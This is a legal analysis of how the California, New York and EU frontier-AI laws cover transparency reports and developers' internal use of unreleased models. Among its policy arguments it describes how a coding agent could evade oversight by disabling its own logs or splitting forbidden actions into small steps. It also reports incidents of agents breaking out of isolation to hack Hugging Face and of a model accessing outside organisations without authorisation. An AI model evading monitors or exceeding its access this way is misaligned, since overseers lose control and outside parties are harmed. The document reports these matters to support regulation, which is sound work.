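A developer may therefore have to update its EU Model Report even when the model's weights have not changed. For example, letting an existing model run programs on a user's computer may change its abilities enough to require an update. The same change requires a state report only if it produces a "substantially modified version", which for a large developer depends mostly on the test in its own framework. A company that sells the same product everywhere would find compliance easier if it wrote that test to match the Code.

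The Commission interprets "model" broadly. If a provider first sold a model in Europe before 2 August 2025 and trained it further in 2026, the result is still the same model on the Commission's reading, and arguably keeps the 2027 deadline for older models. Relying on this for a much stronger version would be risky.

### What falls due at release

The state transparency report goes on the developer's website. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to include:

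- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

None of these items concerns danger, so a smaller developer's report could fit on one page. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

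The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause does not allow it to publish late. Previewing a model to partners makes a public report due, which makes it hard to keep the preview secret. No official has to approve the report, so the developer can release the model as soon as it has published the report.

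The EU's Model Report is longer and is written mainly for the AI Office. A signatory describes the model and its uses, gives detailed reasons for accepting its risks, and names the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It reports all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability, describes its security measures, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires.

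The public may see much less, because the Code requires signatories to publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025, an unofficial online copy). A developer that also deploys the model in California must still publish summaries there.

Suppose a large developer launches a new frontier model worldwide on Monday 1 March 2027 and follows the Code. These dates apply:

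| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Final internal approval of the EU framework, two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | AI Office has the framework, if approval came on 15 February |
| 1 March | California and New York transparency report online; AI Office has the Model Report |
| 22 March | Latest date for the full Model Report if the developer uses the permitted delay |

The delay of up to 15 business days is allowed only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the wider risk picture.

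The framework may be due much earlier than February, because the Code also requires its approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If a developer notified the Commission before pretraining, that deadline would have passed long before launch.

### How New York's trigger changed

New York originally gave "deploy" a wider meaning. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed that December, defined it as using a frontier model or making one foreseeably available to third parties, so the developer's own use counted. The bill made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law.

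A lab whose accountants used an unreleased model to prepare the company's accounts would have counted as deploying it. On a literal reading, so would a lab that used the model to build its successor, because the exception for development covered only developing that model itself.

The wide meaning mattered because developers had to meet the 2025 bill's main duties before deployment. Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models first had to adopt a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, where reasonably possible, and put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion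 in damage, from specified kinds of conduct.

The bill then prohibited deployment that would create such a risk. Because "deploy" included the developer's own use, the prohibition could have stopped a company from using a model internally before any customer had seen it. The Attorney General could have sought a court order to stop the company, as well as penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

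The 2026 amendment, as published by the New York State Legislature, narrows "deploy" to mean giving third parties access and removes the prohibition. It also cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and drops the express power to seek a court order. Deployment now triggers only the transparency report. The duty to have a framework begins when a company becomes a large frontier developer, and separate reporting rules cover internal use.

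The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment moving the date to 1 January 2027, so the old prohibition may technically have been in force for about a week.

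## Covering internal use under the California and New York laws

A large frontier developer has duties in California and New York even for a model it uses only internally. Two parts of its published framework must address internal use. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use. The legal basis for applying EU law to internal use is different and more disputed.

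### The two framework items

Both state laws list the same ten subjects for the framework, and the fourth and tenth concern internal use.

The fourth is how the developer reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Suppose a lab finishes training a coding model in March, plans to give it to all 3,000 of its engineers in April and hopes to sell it in July. Its framework has to describe a review before both the April and July decisions. The company decides who conducts the review, what evidence they see and who makes the final decision. The law doesn't require any particular result, so executives can conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and go ahead anyway, unless the framework rules that out.

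This item of the statute requires only a description of how the company approaches the review, so the public can read about the procedure without learning its results for a particular model. Those results appear only in the transparency report, which a developer never has to publish if it never deploys the model. Some commentary makes the requirement sound stronger. Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, describes a framework that must set out, before extensive internal use, how the company has assessed and reduced the risks and why it thinks this is enough.

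The tenth item is how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. These mechanisms include logs of the model's actions, software that checks those logs for signs of trouble, and rules requiring a person to approve certain commands. A coding agent could get around them by switching off its own log or by splitting a forbidden action into small steps that each look harmless.

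The tenth item covers only catastrophic risk, so a framework doesn't have to discuss an agent that deletes a colleague's files unless the same behaviour could contribute to harm on the scale the statute defines.

### What "extensively" might mean

Neither law defines "extensively". The number of employees who use a model is a poor measure. Five thousand employees who use it to draft emails would count as extensive use, while ten researchers who run thousands of copies with permission to change the company's training code might not. The researchers' use is far more dangerous. Measuring the computing power used to run the model would capture it, but would also include large volumes of safe work.

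A better test would look at what the model can do inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It distinguishes this from public release by the system's safeguards and permissions, who has privileged access to it, and whether the company applies it to high-value work such as AI research. A framework could define extensive use by the same features, for example as any use in which the model changes company systems without a person approving each change.

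Internal use can also become extensive without anyone deciding that it should. A company might give a model to one team in May and another in June, and find by August that half its staff rely on it. The fourth item ties the review to a decision, so if a framework doesn't name a trigger, the company could say that no decision took place.

Neither statute settles the word's meaning, so the developer's own definition will probably matter most. A large developer must comply with its own framework, but if the framework doesn't define the word, an Attorney General would have to persuade a court of its meaning after the event.

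Only the fourth item is limited to extensive internal use. The tenth item and the duty to send summaries both refer only to "internal use", so both can cover a small team's risky experiment with an unreleased model, even if nobody would call the use extensive.

### The summaries

Both states require a summary every three months by default. In California, a large developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, without needing its consent. In New York, the quarterly schedule applies unless the Department of Financial Services agrees to the developer's request for a different one. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* gives the same reading of the New York law.

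A developer could therefore switch to reporting twice a year in California by sending a letter. It would gain little, because it would still be writing quarterly summaries for New York. California requires only that the schedule be reasonable, and a yearly schedule would be hard to defend for a company that replaces its best model every few months.

Neither law gives a date for the first summary. If the three months run from the day each law takes effect, the first summary is due on 1 April 2026 in California and 1 April 2027 in New York. On that count, a developer on the default schedule owed California three summaries by the start of October 2026.

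The laws also specify very little about what an internal-use summary must contain. Both list what a large developer must summarise in its public transparency report, but neither has such a list for the internal-use summary, so a developer could try to satisfy the duty with a few paragraphs. However, both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in statements that aren't public. A summary that left out an assessment's worst finding could breach this prohibition, unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith.

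An earlier version of California's SB 53 was stronger. As of July 2025, the bill would have required a developer to publish its internal-use assessments on its website, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The developer would have set the schedule, in days, in its safety protocol. By September, lawmakers had replaced publication with confidential summaries, one of a series of changes meant to address opponents' objections, according to a second analysis by the same committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

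### When there is no assessment to summarise

The duty is to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this duty does not require a developer to send anything if it has made no assessment.

The framework closes part of this gap. The tenth item covers how the developer assesses risk from internal use, and the developer must follow what it wrote, so a promise to assess becomes enforceable. Suppose a framework commits the company to assessing each model before more than 200 employees use it, and again every quarter. If the company skips the July assessment, it has breached its framework, even if it has not breached the summary duty.

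A developer could avoid that by promising less. It might write that it assesses internal use "where appropriate" and then rarely do so. A court might well accept such a vague commitment, but it would probably not accept a statement that the developer doesn't assess internal use at all. The committee's September analysis gives some support for allowing such a statement in California, since it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks. But the statute lists "assessing and managing" the risk as something the framework has to describe, which is an odd way to refer to something optional.

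A developer can also weaken its promise later, but it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. A company that dropped its quarterly assessments would therefore have to explain why in public. For a company with a reputation to protect, having to do so may matter more than the threat of a penalty.

"Any assessment" can also cover too much. A research team's rough notes on whether a new agent could disable its monitor are arguably an assessment, and so is every draft of the final report. The developer can keep the duty manageable by defining in its framework what counts as a completed assessment. If none is completed in a quarter, neither law clearly requires the developer to report that, but a one-line letter would show the state that it hasn't forgotten.

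### Developers below the revenue line

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less are not required to have a framework or send summaries, however powerful their models are.

The transparency report partly makes up for this when a company sells its model, but a company that uses its model only internally publishes no report. A start-up that had raised $5 billion, trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and used it only to design better models would have almost no revenue. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but neither state would routinely learn that the model existed.

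The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered this company. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it applied the internal-use duties to all of them. The committee then proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor sign of the risk from internal use, because a company that withholds its best model from customers gives up the income that would bring it within the law.

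### Who gets to read the summaries

The two states handle the summaries differently once they arrive.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
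| Staff access | Only personnel with a specific need to know | Only personnel authorised to know |
| Passing summaries to other agencies | No express power | Express power, and the office must consider sending them to the Attorney General |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt, though the clause cites the wrong section |
| Annual report to lawmakers | The office's report covers only critical safety incidents | From 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |

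The difference in the row on other agencies has the most practical effect. In California, the Attorney General enforces the law but doesn't receive the summaries. The clause that lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies covers incident and whistleblower reports but not the summaries. The Attorney General might still obtain a summary through an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. New York's office can send a summary directly to the official who can sue over it.

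New York's exemption from public records requests contains a drafting error. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Although a journalist could argue that the exemption therefore protects nothing, a court would probably correct the mistake, because section 1422 directs the office to let developers submit the reports confidentially.

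### "Approaches" and "handles"

The ten framework items are nearly identical in the two laws, but California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each item, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

A framework might say of internal use, "We consider the risks of internal use when we expand access to a new model, drawing on our pre-release evaluations." That might be enough in California because it describes an approach. It would probably not be enough in New York, because it doesn't say which evaluations the company runs, who looks at the results or what happens when a model does badly. New York's word "handles" also suggests current practice, while a company can have an approach to something it has never done.

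In New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document, so a framework that is too vague could be a violation even if the company follows it fully.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a description "in specific detail", which is close to New York's wording. California lawmakers dropped the phrase, which makes it harder to argue that "approaches" implies the same thing. A company covered by both laws should write to the New York standard and publish the same text for California.

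### Guidance so far

California has given developers little advice on writing the summaries. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Its text on the summaries mostly repeats the statute, with no template, minimum content or explanation of "extensively".

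The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs developers to the same centre. The department is also collecting public comments on the three definitions it must review every year. These do not include "extensively", and the statute gives the department no role in interpreting that word.

California also has not settled how much detail a framework needs. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer, lists this among the choices the state faces early in implementation. The group expects these choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

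New York's office is newer still. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office has since opened its registration portal, but it does not appear to have issued any rule on the summaries, and the law takes effect in less than a month.

The RAISE Act lets the office adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a rule that developers send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to define "extensively", prescribe the contents of a summary or require a statement when there is nothing to summarise. Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would go further than the examples in the rulemaking section, which all concern information. A rule ordering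 developers to build a shutdown mechanism would invite a lawsuit, and a statute requiring one would be easier to defend.

### The case for covering internal use

Supporters of these duties argue that developers use their models before anyone else can, and that some of the worst risks could arise in that period.

There is now some direct evidence of what companies do with their unreleased models. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR reported in its *June 2026 progress report*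 (2026) that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies.

Internal models were reportedly about two months ahead of public ones on average. If that figure is right, a typical model could enter internal use the day after one quarterly summary and reach customers before the next. Its public transparency report would then come out first, and the summary would add little to it.

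Covering internal use adds much more for a model that stays inside the company. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A shelved model doesn't trigger a transparency report. If the company kept using the model for its own work, the framework and the summaries would be the main state duties covering it, apart from incident reporting. Companies also have the clearest warning that something is wrong with models they shelve for this reason.

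Companies may also run internal models with weaker protections. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity, but it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

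That incident is strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company. It is weaker evidence about everyday internal use, such as helping staff with ordinary coding, because the agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safeguards off.

California's legislature heard a version of this argument before it passed SB 53. In its September analysis, the committee stressed the value of the summaries because the most serious dangers could appear long before a release, when no transparency report yet exists. It relied on the working group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier, stricter bill. That group warned that sufficiently capable systems may learn to deceive and to get around oversight, and noted that rules on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. Stix and colleagues found similar rules in other industries,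 including those that work with dangerous pathogens and new pesticides.

Competition could make internal use more important over time. Stix and colleagues argue that AI research is among the scarcest and most valuable labour a lab has, so a lab whose model can do that research may prefer to keep the model away from rivals. They conceded in April 2025 that outsiders knew very little about internal deployment. The METR pilot has since provided some information about four companies, but outsiders still know little about internal use in the rest of the industry. The summaries should at least give two state offices some information about it.

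Periodic reporting also has an advantage over checks at launch. METR argues that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a whole company at intervals is much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. A company's exposure to these risks depends on everything it runs at once, how its monitoring works and how much its staff rely on AI agents. The quarterly summaries are also periodic, but they are much less thorough than METR's exercise because the company summarises its own assessment and nobody else has to see the model.

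### Objections and replies

Companies and their critics have opposite complaints about secrecy. A company could fear that a document describing how its strongest model might escape the company's monitoring would help a thief or a competitor. Confidential summaries, limits on which officials can read them and the exemption from public records requests address that fear. The company also writes the summary, so it decides how much technical detail to include.

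The critics' complaint is harder to answer. Customers and independent researchers can test a developer's claims about a model it sells, but outsiders can't test claims about a model they can't access, so the public has to trust that the summaries are candid and that officials understand them. The public framework and whistleblowers give some protection, but California narrowed its whistleblower clause to exclude contractors, and New York has no equivalent.

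Sharing the summaries with more officials would help without making them public. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports securely with other states. New York's law allows the office to send summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. California's office would probably need an amendment before it could routinely do the same. Either state could also publish a yearly account with company names removed, but there are so few large frontier developers that readers might guess which company an account describes.

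The paperwork is a small burden, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford four summaries a year, and one summary could serve both states. The review before extensive internal use could be a bigger burden, because a lab that waits two weeks for a committee loses two weeks of the faster research the model would allow. But neither law sets a waiting period or a minimum test, so a company that finds its review too slow can redesign it. AEI defends this approach in general terms, arguing that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

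The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI had also opposed the law, but in August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This makes it harder to argue that a leading lab can't operate under the law's duties, though one company's change of mind after an embarrassing incident doesn't prove that they are easy to meet.

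Enforcement is the most serious problem. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This objection is strongest for internal use, which leaves few traces outside the company. The penalties are also modest, with a maximum in California of $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe the duty.

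An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised assessment can compare the public framework with what happened and report a specific breach to the Attorney General. Without the framework, the employee could report only a general worry. The rule against false statements also gives executives a reason to be careful about what they sign. But these protections depend on someone inside the company speaking up, and on officials who can tell a serious assessment from a superficial one.

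California may soon go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Recursive self-improvement would take place almost entirely inside a company. The recommendations are not law, but if adopted they would let outsiders check what developers now report about themselves.

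The METR pilot suggests that such checks are practical, since four leading companies voluntarily let an outside organisation examine their best internal models. A law would matter most for a company that refuses such checks.

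## Deciding whether EU law reaches internal use

The EU AI Act has no clause on internal use like the ones in California and New York, and lawyers disagree about whether its systemic-risk duties cover a model that only the developer uses. The dispute is mainly about Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, and Recital 97. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its articles, and courts use them to help interpret it.

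Some developers can avoid the dispute because their model is already on the Union market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat later versions from one pretraining run as the same model. A company that sells a model in the EU therefore already has duties for a stronger, unreleased version from the same run that it gives to its own engineers. The dispute matters when a model comes from a new pretraining run and the company has not yet supplied it to anyone in the EU.

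### The narrow reading

Article 2(1)(a) covers a provider that does any of these things in the Union:

- places an AI system on the market
- puts an AI system into service
- places a general-purpose AI model on the market

The list does not include putting a model into service, the activity that covers a company's own use. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) or for the provider's own use in the Union.

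Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The systemic-risk duties apply to providers of models. On the narrow reading, a company that uses its own model internally may have put a system into service, but it has not placed a model on the market, so it has no systemic-risk duties.

The recital supports this reading in two places. The model duties should apply "once" a model is on the market. They should also "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model to summarise staff meetings would probably meet both conditions. Using the model to run customers' billing would probably fail the condition about third parties, and using it to rank job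 applicants in Berlin would fail the condition about rights.

General EU product law also supports the narrow reading, though imperfectly. The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules, has long excluded products that a company makes for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use. The AI Act expressly covers own use of systems but not of models. A trade association's guidance, EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), reproduces the Blue Guide passage. However, Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) points out that the current edition of the Blue Guide also has an example suggesting that a manufacturer places a product on the market by supplying it to its own employees, which appears to conflict with the own-use rule.

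### From an internal system to the model inside it

A chapter of a legal commentary on the Act explains the broad reading in detail. Pistillo (2026) tests arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and leaves the question open, but finds some grounds for coverage more persuasive than others.

Pistillo first considers AI systems. A provider can be established anywhere in the world. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether outsiders can use it, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. An American lab that gives an internal assistant to its staff in Munich has therefore arguably put a system into service in the Union, even if it never sells the assistant.

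According to Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties for models then apply alongside any duties for the system.

If that is right, it covers most of what frontier developers do with their models internally. To write code or run experiments, a model needs an interface, access to files and permission to run programs, and adding those parts makes it a system. The European Commission's service desk for the Act takes a similar view of AI agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and usually have an interface. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive route for models. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises Pistillo's analysis, goes further and calls the narrow reading unpersuasive for the same reason.

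The recital's next sentence is a serious obstacle, because it exempts purely internal processes. The words "in any case" most naturally mean that the exemption applies even when the integration rule would otherwise cover the model. On that reading, an assistant that only helps the Munich staff organise their own notes would be exempt, even though it is a system in service in the Union.

The integration rule also appears only in a recital. The Court of Justice has held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot justify departing from the articles. A developer could argue that the recital adds a way of placing a model on the market that Articles 2 and 3 do not contain. The Commission could reply that the recital only clarifies a loose definition, since Article 3(10) already covers supplying a model for "use" in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

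Pistillo also argues that leaving out internal models could distort enforcement, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on weaker models but not to the most capable models or the systems that contain them. This objection is weaker against the usual narrow reading, which removes only the model duties. The system duties would still apply to an internal system built on a very capable model, as they would to any other. The systemic-risk duties would not apply to the model itself, which is a good reason to amend the Act but a weaker reason to interpret it differently.

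### What "always" adds

Another sentence of *Recital 97* may take the exemption away from the most capable models. Right after the exemption for internal processes, the recital provides that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of their potentially significant negative effects. The sentences can be read together to mean that a provider that builds its model into an internal system has placed it on the market, but is excused if the use is purely internal and the model does not have systemic risk.

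For a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the broad reading of the recital is probably the better one, because it gives the sentence a purpose. The narrow reading depends on the word "relevant". On that reading, a duty is relevant to a model only if the model meets the conditions for it, including placement on the market. The sentence would then not change when the duties begin, but it would also add very little, and its position right after an exemption for internal use would be hard to explain. A court could still decide that a recital cannot have as much legal effect as the broad reading requires.

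A lab that uses an unreleased model only to help design its successor could also argue that the model is not a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, so "always" does not apply to it. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from that definition, and the recital adds that this must be their sole purpose.

That exclusion fits a prototype that researchers are still studying better than a finished model that does research work every day. It also ends when the provider places the model on the market. If building the model into an internal agent counts as placement, the exclusion ends on the day the agent goes into service. Neither side can therefore rely on the exclusion without first showing that it is right about market placement.

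### The Commission's example

The European Commission has taken a position between the narrow and broad readings. Its examples of placing a model on the market include a company's internal use of the model, if that use either is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point for companies checking whether they are covered.

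The example relies on reading the recital's exemption in reverse, but a use that falls outside an exemption does not automatically fall within the rule. A developer could accept that its billing process is essential to customers and still argue that nobody has supplied a model on the market. The best reply is that the exemption would be pointless if the rule never covered internal use.

The example does not single out systemic-risk models. This omission is only weak evidence against the "always" argument. The Commission could have said there that every internal use of such a model counts, but the list covers all general-purpose models and calls for a case-by-case assessment. Even so, a company whose internal use meets neither condition has a respectable argument that the Commission's published view does not cover that use.

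Neither the recital nor the guidelines define "essential". A sensible test is what would happen to customers if the company switched the model off. The process is essential if payments would stop or the API would go down, but probably not if engineers would only work more slowly. Cases in between are harder, such as a model that monitors the company's servers for attacks, where customers would notice nothing until an attack succeeded. Since the guidelines will steer enforcement, a developer should at least apply this test to every internal use that involves people or customers in the EU.

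### Routes that reach less far

Pistillo also considers a wider meaning of "placing on the market". Article 3(10) refers to supply for use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", and under the Blue Guide, commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation expressly includes use in the trader's own business. By analogy, a lab that gives a model to its own staff in Europe would be placing it on the market.

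This reading would remove nearly all the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and Pistillo doubts that it respects the natural meaning of the words. The Act also defines putting into service by use "in the Union" and placing on the market by use "on the Union market", which suggests that its drafters meant different things. The Blue Guide's own-use rule is another reason to prefer the integration route.

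Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. It does not limit what they use a system for, so a company whose staff in Madrid use an internal agent could be a deployer, even if its office on another continent built the agent. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the Union. Pistillo's example is a foreign lab whose internal system automates AI research abroad and whose European staff then use the results.

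These two provisions apply only to AI systems. They can create duties for a system's provider or user, but they don't make anyone the provider of a model on the market, so they cannot trigger the systemic-risk duties unless the integration rule also applies. A company covered only because its output is used in Europe would have far less to do than one covered as a model provider.

### The exemption for scientific research

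Article 2(6) excludes from the AI Act systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer that uses a model internally for AI research might hope to rely on this exclusion.

The exemption is difficult to use because its wording includes "specifically" and "sole", so a system or model qualifies only if the developer built it for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. A general-purpose model that also drafts emails or writes product code does not qualify. Recital 25 adds that any other system used for research stays under the Act. It treats "product-oriented" research separately, as exempt only until the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(8) contains a related exclusion for development work before that point.

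The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines product-oriented research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The EU's chemicals agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, typically at laboratory scale. Pistillo draws two tests from this comparison, the scale of the research and its purpose.

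Some AI research would pass both tests. Researchers train "model organisms", models with a planted flaw, for example to test whether safety training removes a hidden trigger. Others train models to study their internal computations. OpenAI, for example, trained models similar to its old GPT-2 but forced most of the weights to zero, which made their computations easier to understand. A model used to find ways to run the company's chips more efficiently, or to fix weaknesses in its current products through reinforcement learning, is doing product-oriented research, so the law would still cover it.

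Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison is uncertain. Many pure science projects are enormous. A paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider had about 3,000 authors. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not mention scale and defines scientific research broadly, including applied and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to apply as a test, because a general discovery about how models learn can become the basis of next year's product. It is still the safer of the two tests, since Recital 25 at least mentions product-oriented research, while nothing in the Act refers to quantity or laboratory conditions.

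Article 2(6) also refers to systems "or" models. A lab could therefore put its ordinary general-purpose model into a system it built only for scientific work and argue that, if the system is exempt, putting it into service cannot bring the model under the Act. Pistillo treats the meaning of "or" as an open question. The argument would fail as soon as staff used the system for product development, so a lab relying on it needs separate access permissions and logs that show who used the system and why.

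### What the AI Office did in 2026

The dispute became practical in the autumn, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the details from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It had first reviewed documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient.

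Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's technical report on the hack attributes the broadest confirmed role to a research model the company used only internally. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the EU AI Act because it stays in-house. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for the next. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers contest the Act's reach.

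The requests show that the AI Office is willing to ask about unreleased models, but they don't commit it to a reading of Article 2. Both companies have other models on the European market, so the AI Office already supervises them. Thomas Regnier was similarly cautious about the Act when he discussed Mythos in April, relying on Anthropic's commitment to the Code of Practice. Both incidents also raise the separate question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, so even a formal decision about them might not settle whether it covers an ordinary office tool.

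### Three internal uses

In the three cases below, an American developer has a model from a new pretraining run, trained with 2×10^26 operations, and has not supplied it to anyone outside the company.

| | Coding agent for US staff only | Same agent for a Paris office | Screening of EU customers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in service for own use in the Union | No | Yes | Unclear if staff and servers are elsewhere |
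| Integration rule brings in the model | No | Yes, if "always" overrides the exemption | Yes, if the system is in service in the Union |
| Commission's example of internal processes | Only if essential to a service in Europe | Only if essential to a service or affecting rights | Yes |
| Output used in the Union (system duties only) | Only if code or results go to Europe | Yes | Yes |
| Likely position | Outside the model duties | Disputed, so prepare as if covered | Covered |

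If the company gives the agent only to 2,000 engineers in Seattle and Austin, and nobody in the EU can log in, then no system is in service in the EU and the integration rule does not apply. The word "always" is unlikely to change this, since it cannot sensibly extend the duties to a model with no link to the EU.

The position is less secure if, besides writing code, the agent installs updates and repairs faults in an API that European customers use. The Commission could argue that this process is essential to a service, and the company's best reply would be that the model itself never reached the Union market. The company should therefore keep a list of the live European services that depend on the agent. SB 53 applies to the agent whether or not EU law does, because the law's framework duty covers internal use.

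Once 50 engineers in Paris can use the agent, the company has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. It can still claim the internal-use exemption if the engineers work only on internal tools. That may not be enough if the model has systemic risk, because recital 97 of the AI Act provides that such models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. A cautious developer should assume that the AI Office would rely on that sentence.

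The exemption is harder to claim if the Paris office is a separate French company, as foreign companies' offices often are. The American parent would then be supplying the agent to another legal person for use in the subsidiary's business. This looks more like ordinary supply on the Union market than own use, and the subsidiary might count as a third party.

The phrase "in the Union" is hard to apply in borderline cases, and Pistillo treats its meaning as unsettled. If an engineer from Austin uses the agent in Lisbon for a week, that is a weak basis for saying that the company has put it into service in Portugal. A data centre in Ireland that runs the agent for staff in the United States is a closer case, because the computing happens in the Union but the use does not. A company that wants a clear answer can keep both its users and its servers outside the EU until it is ready to comply.

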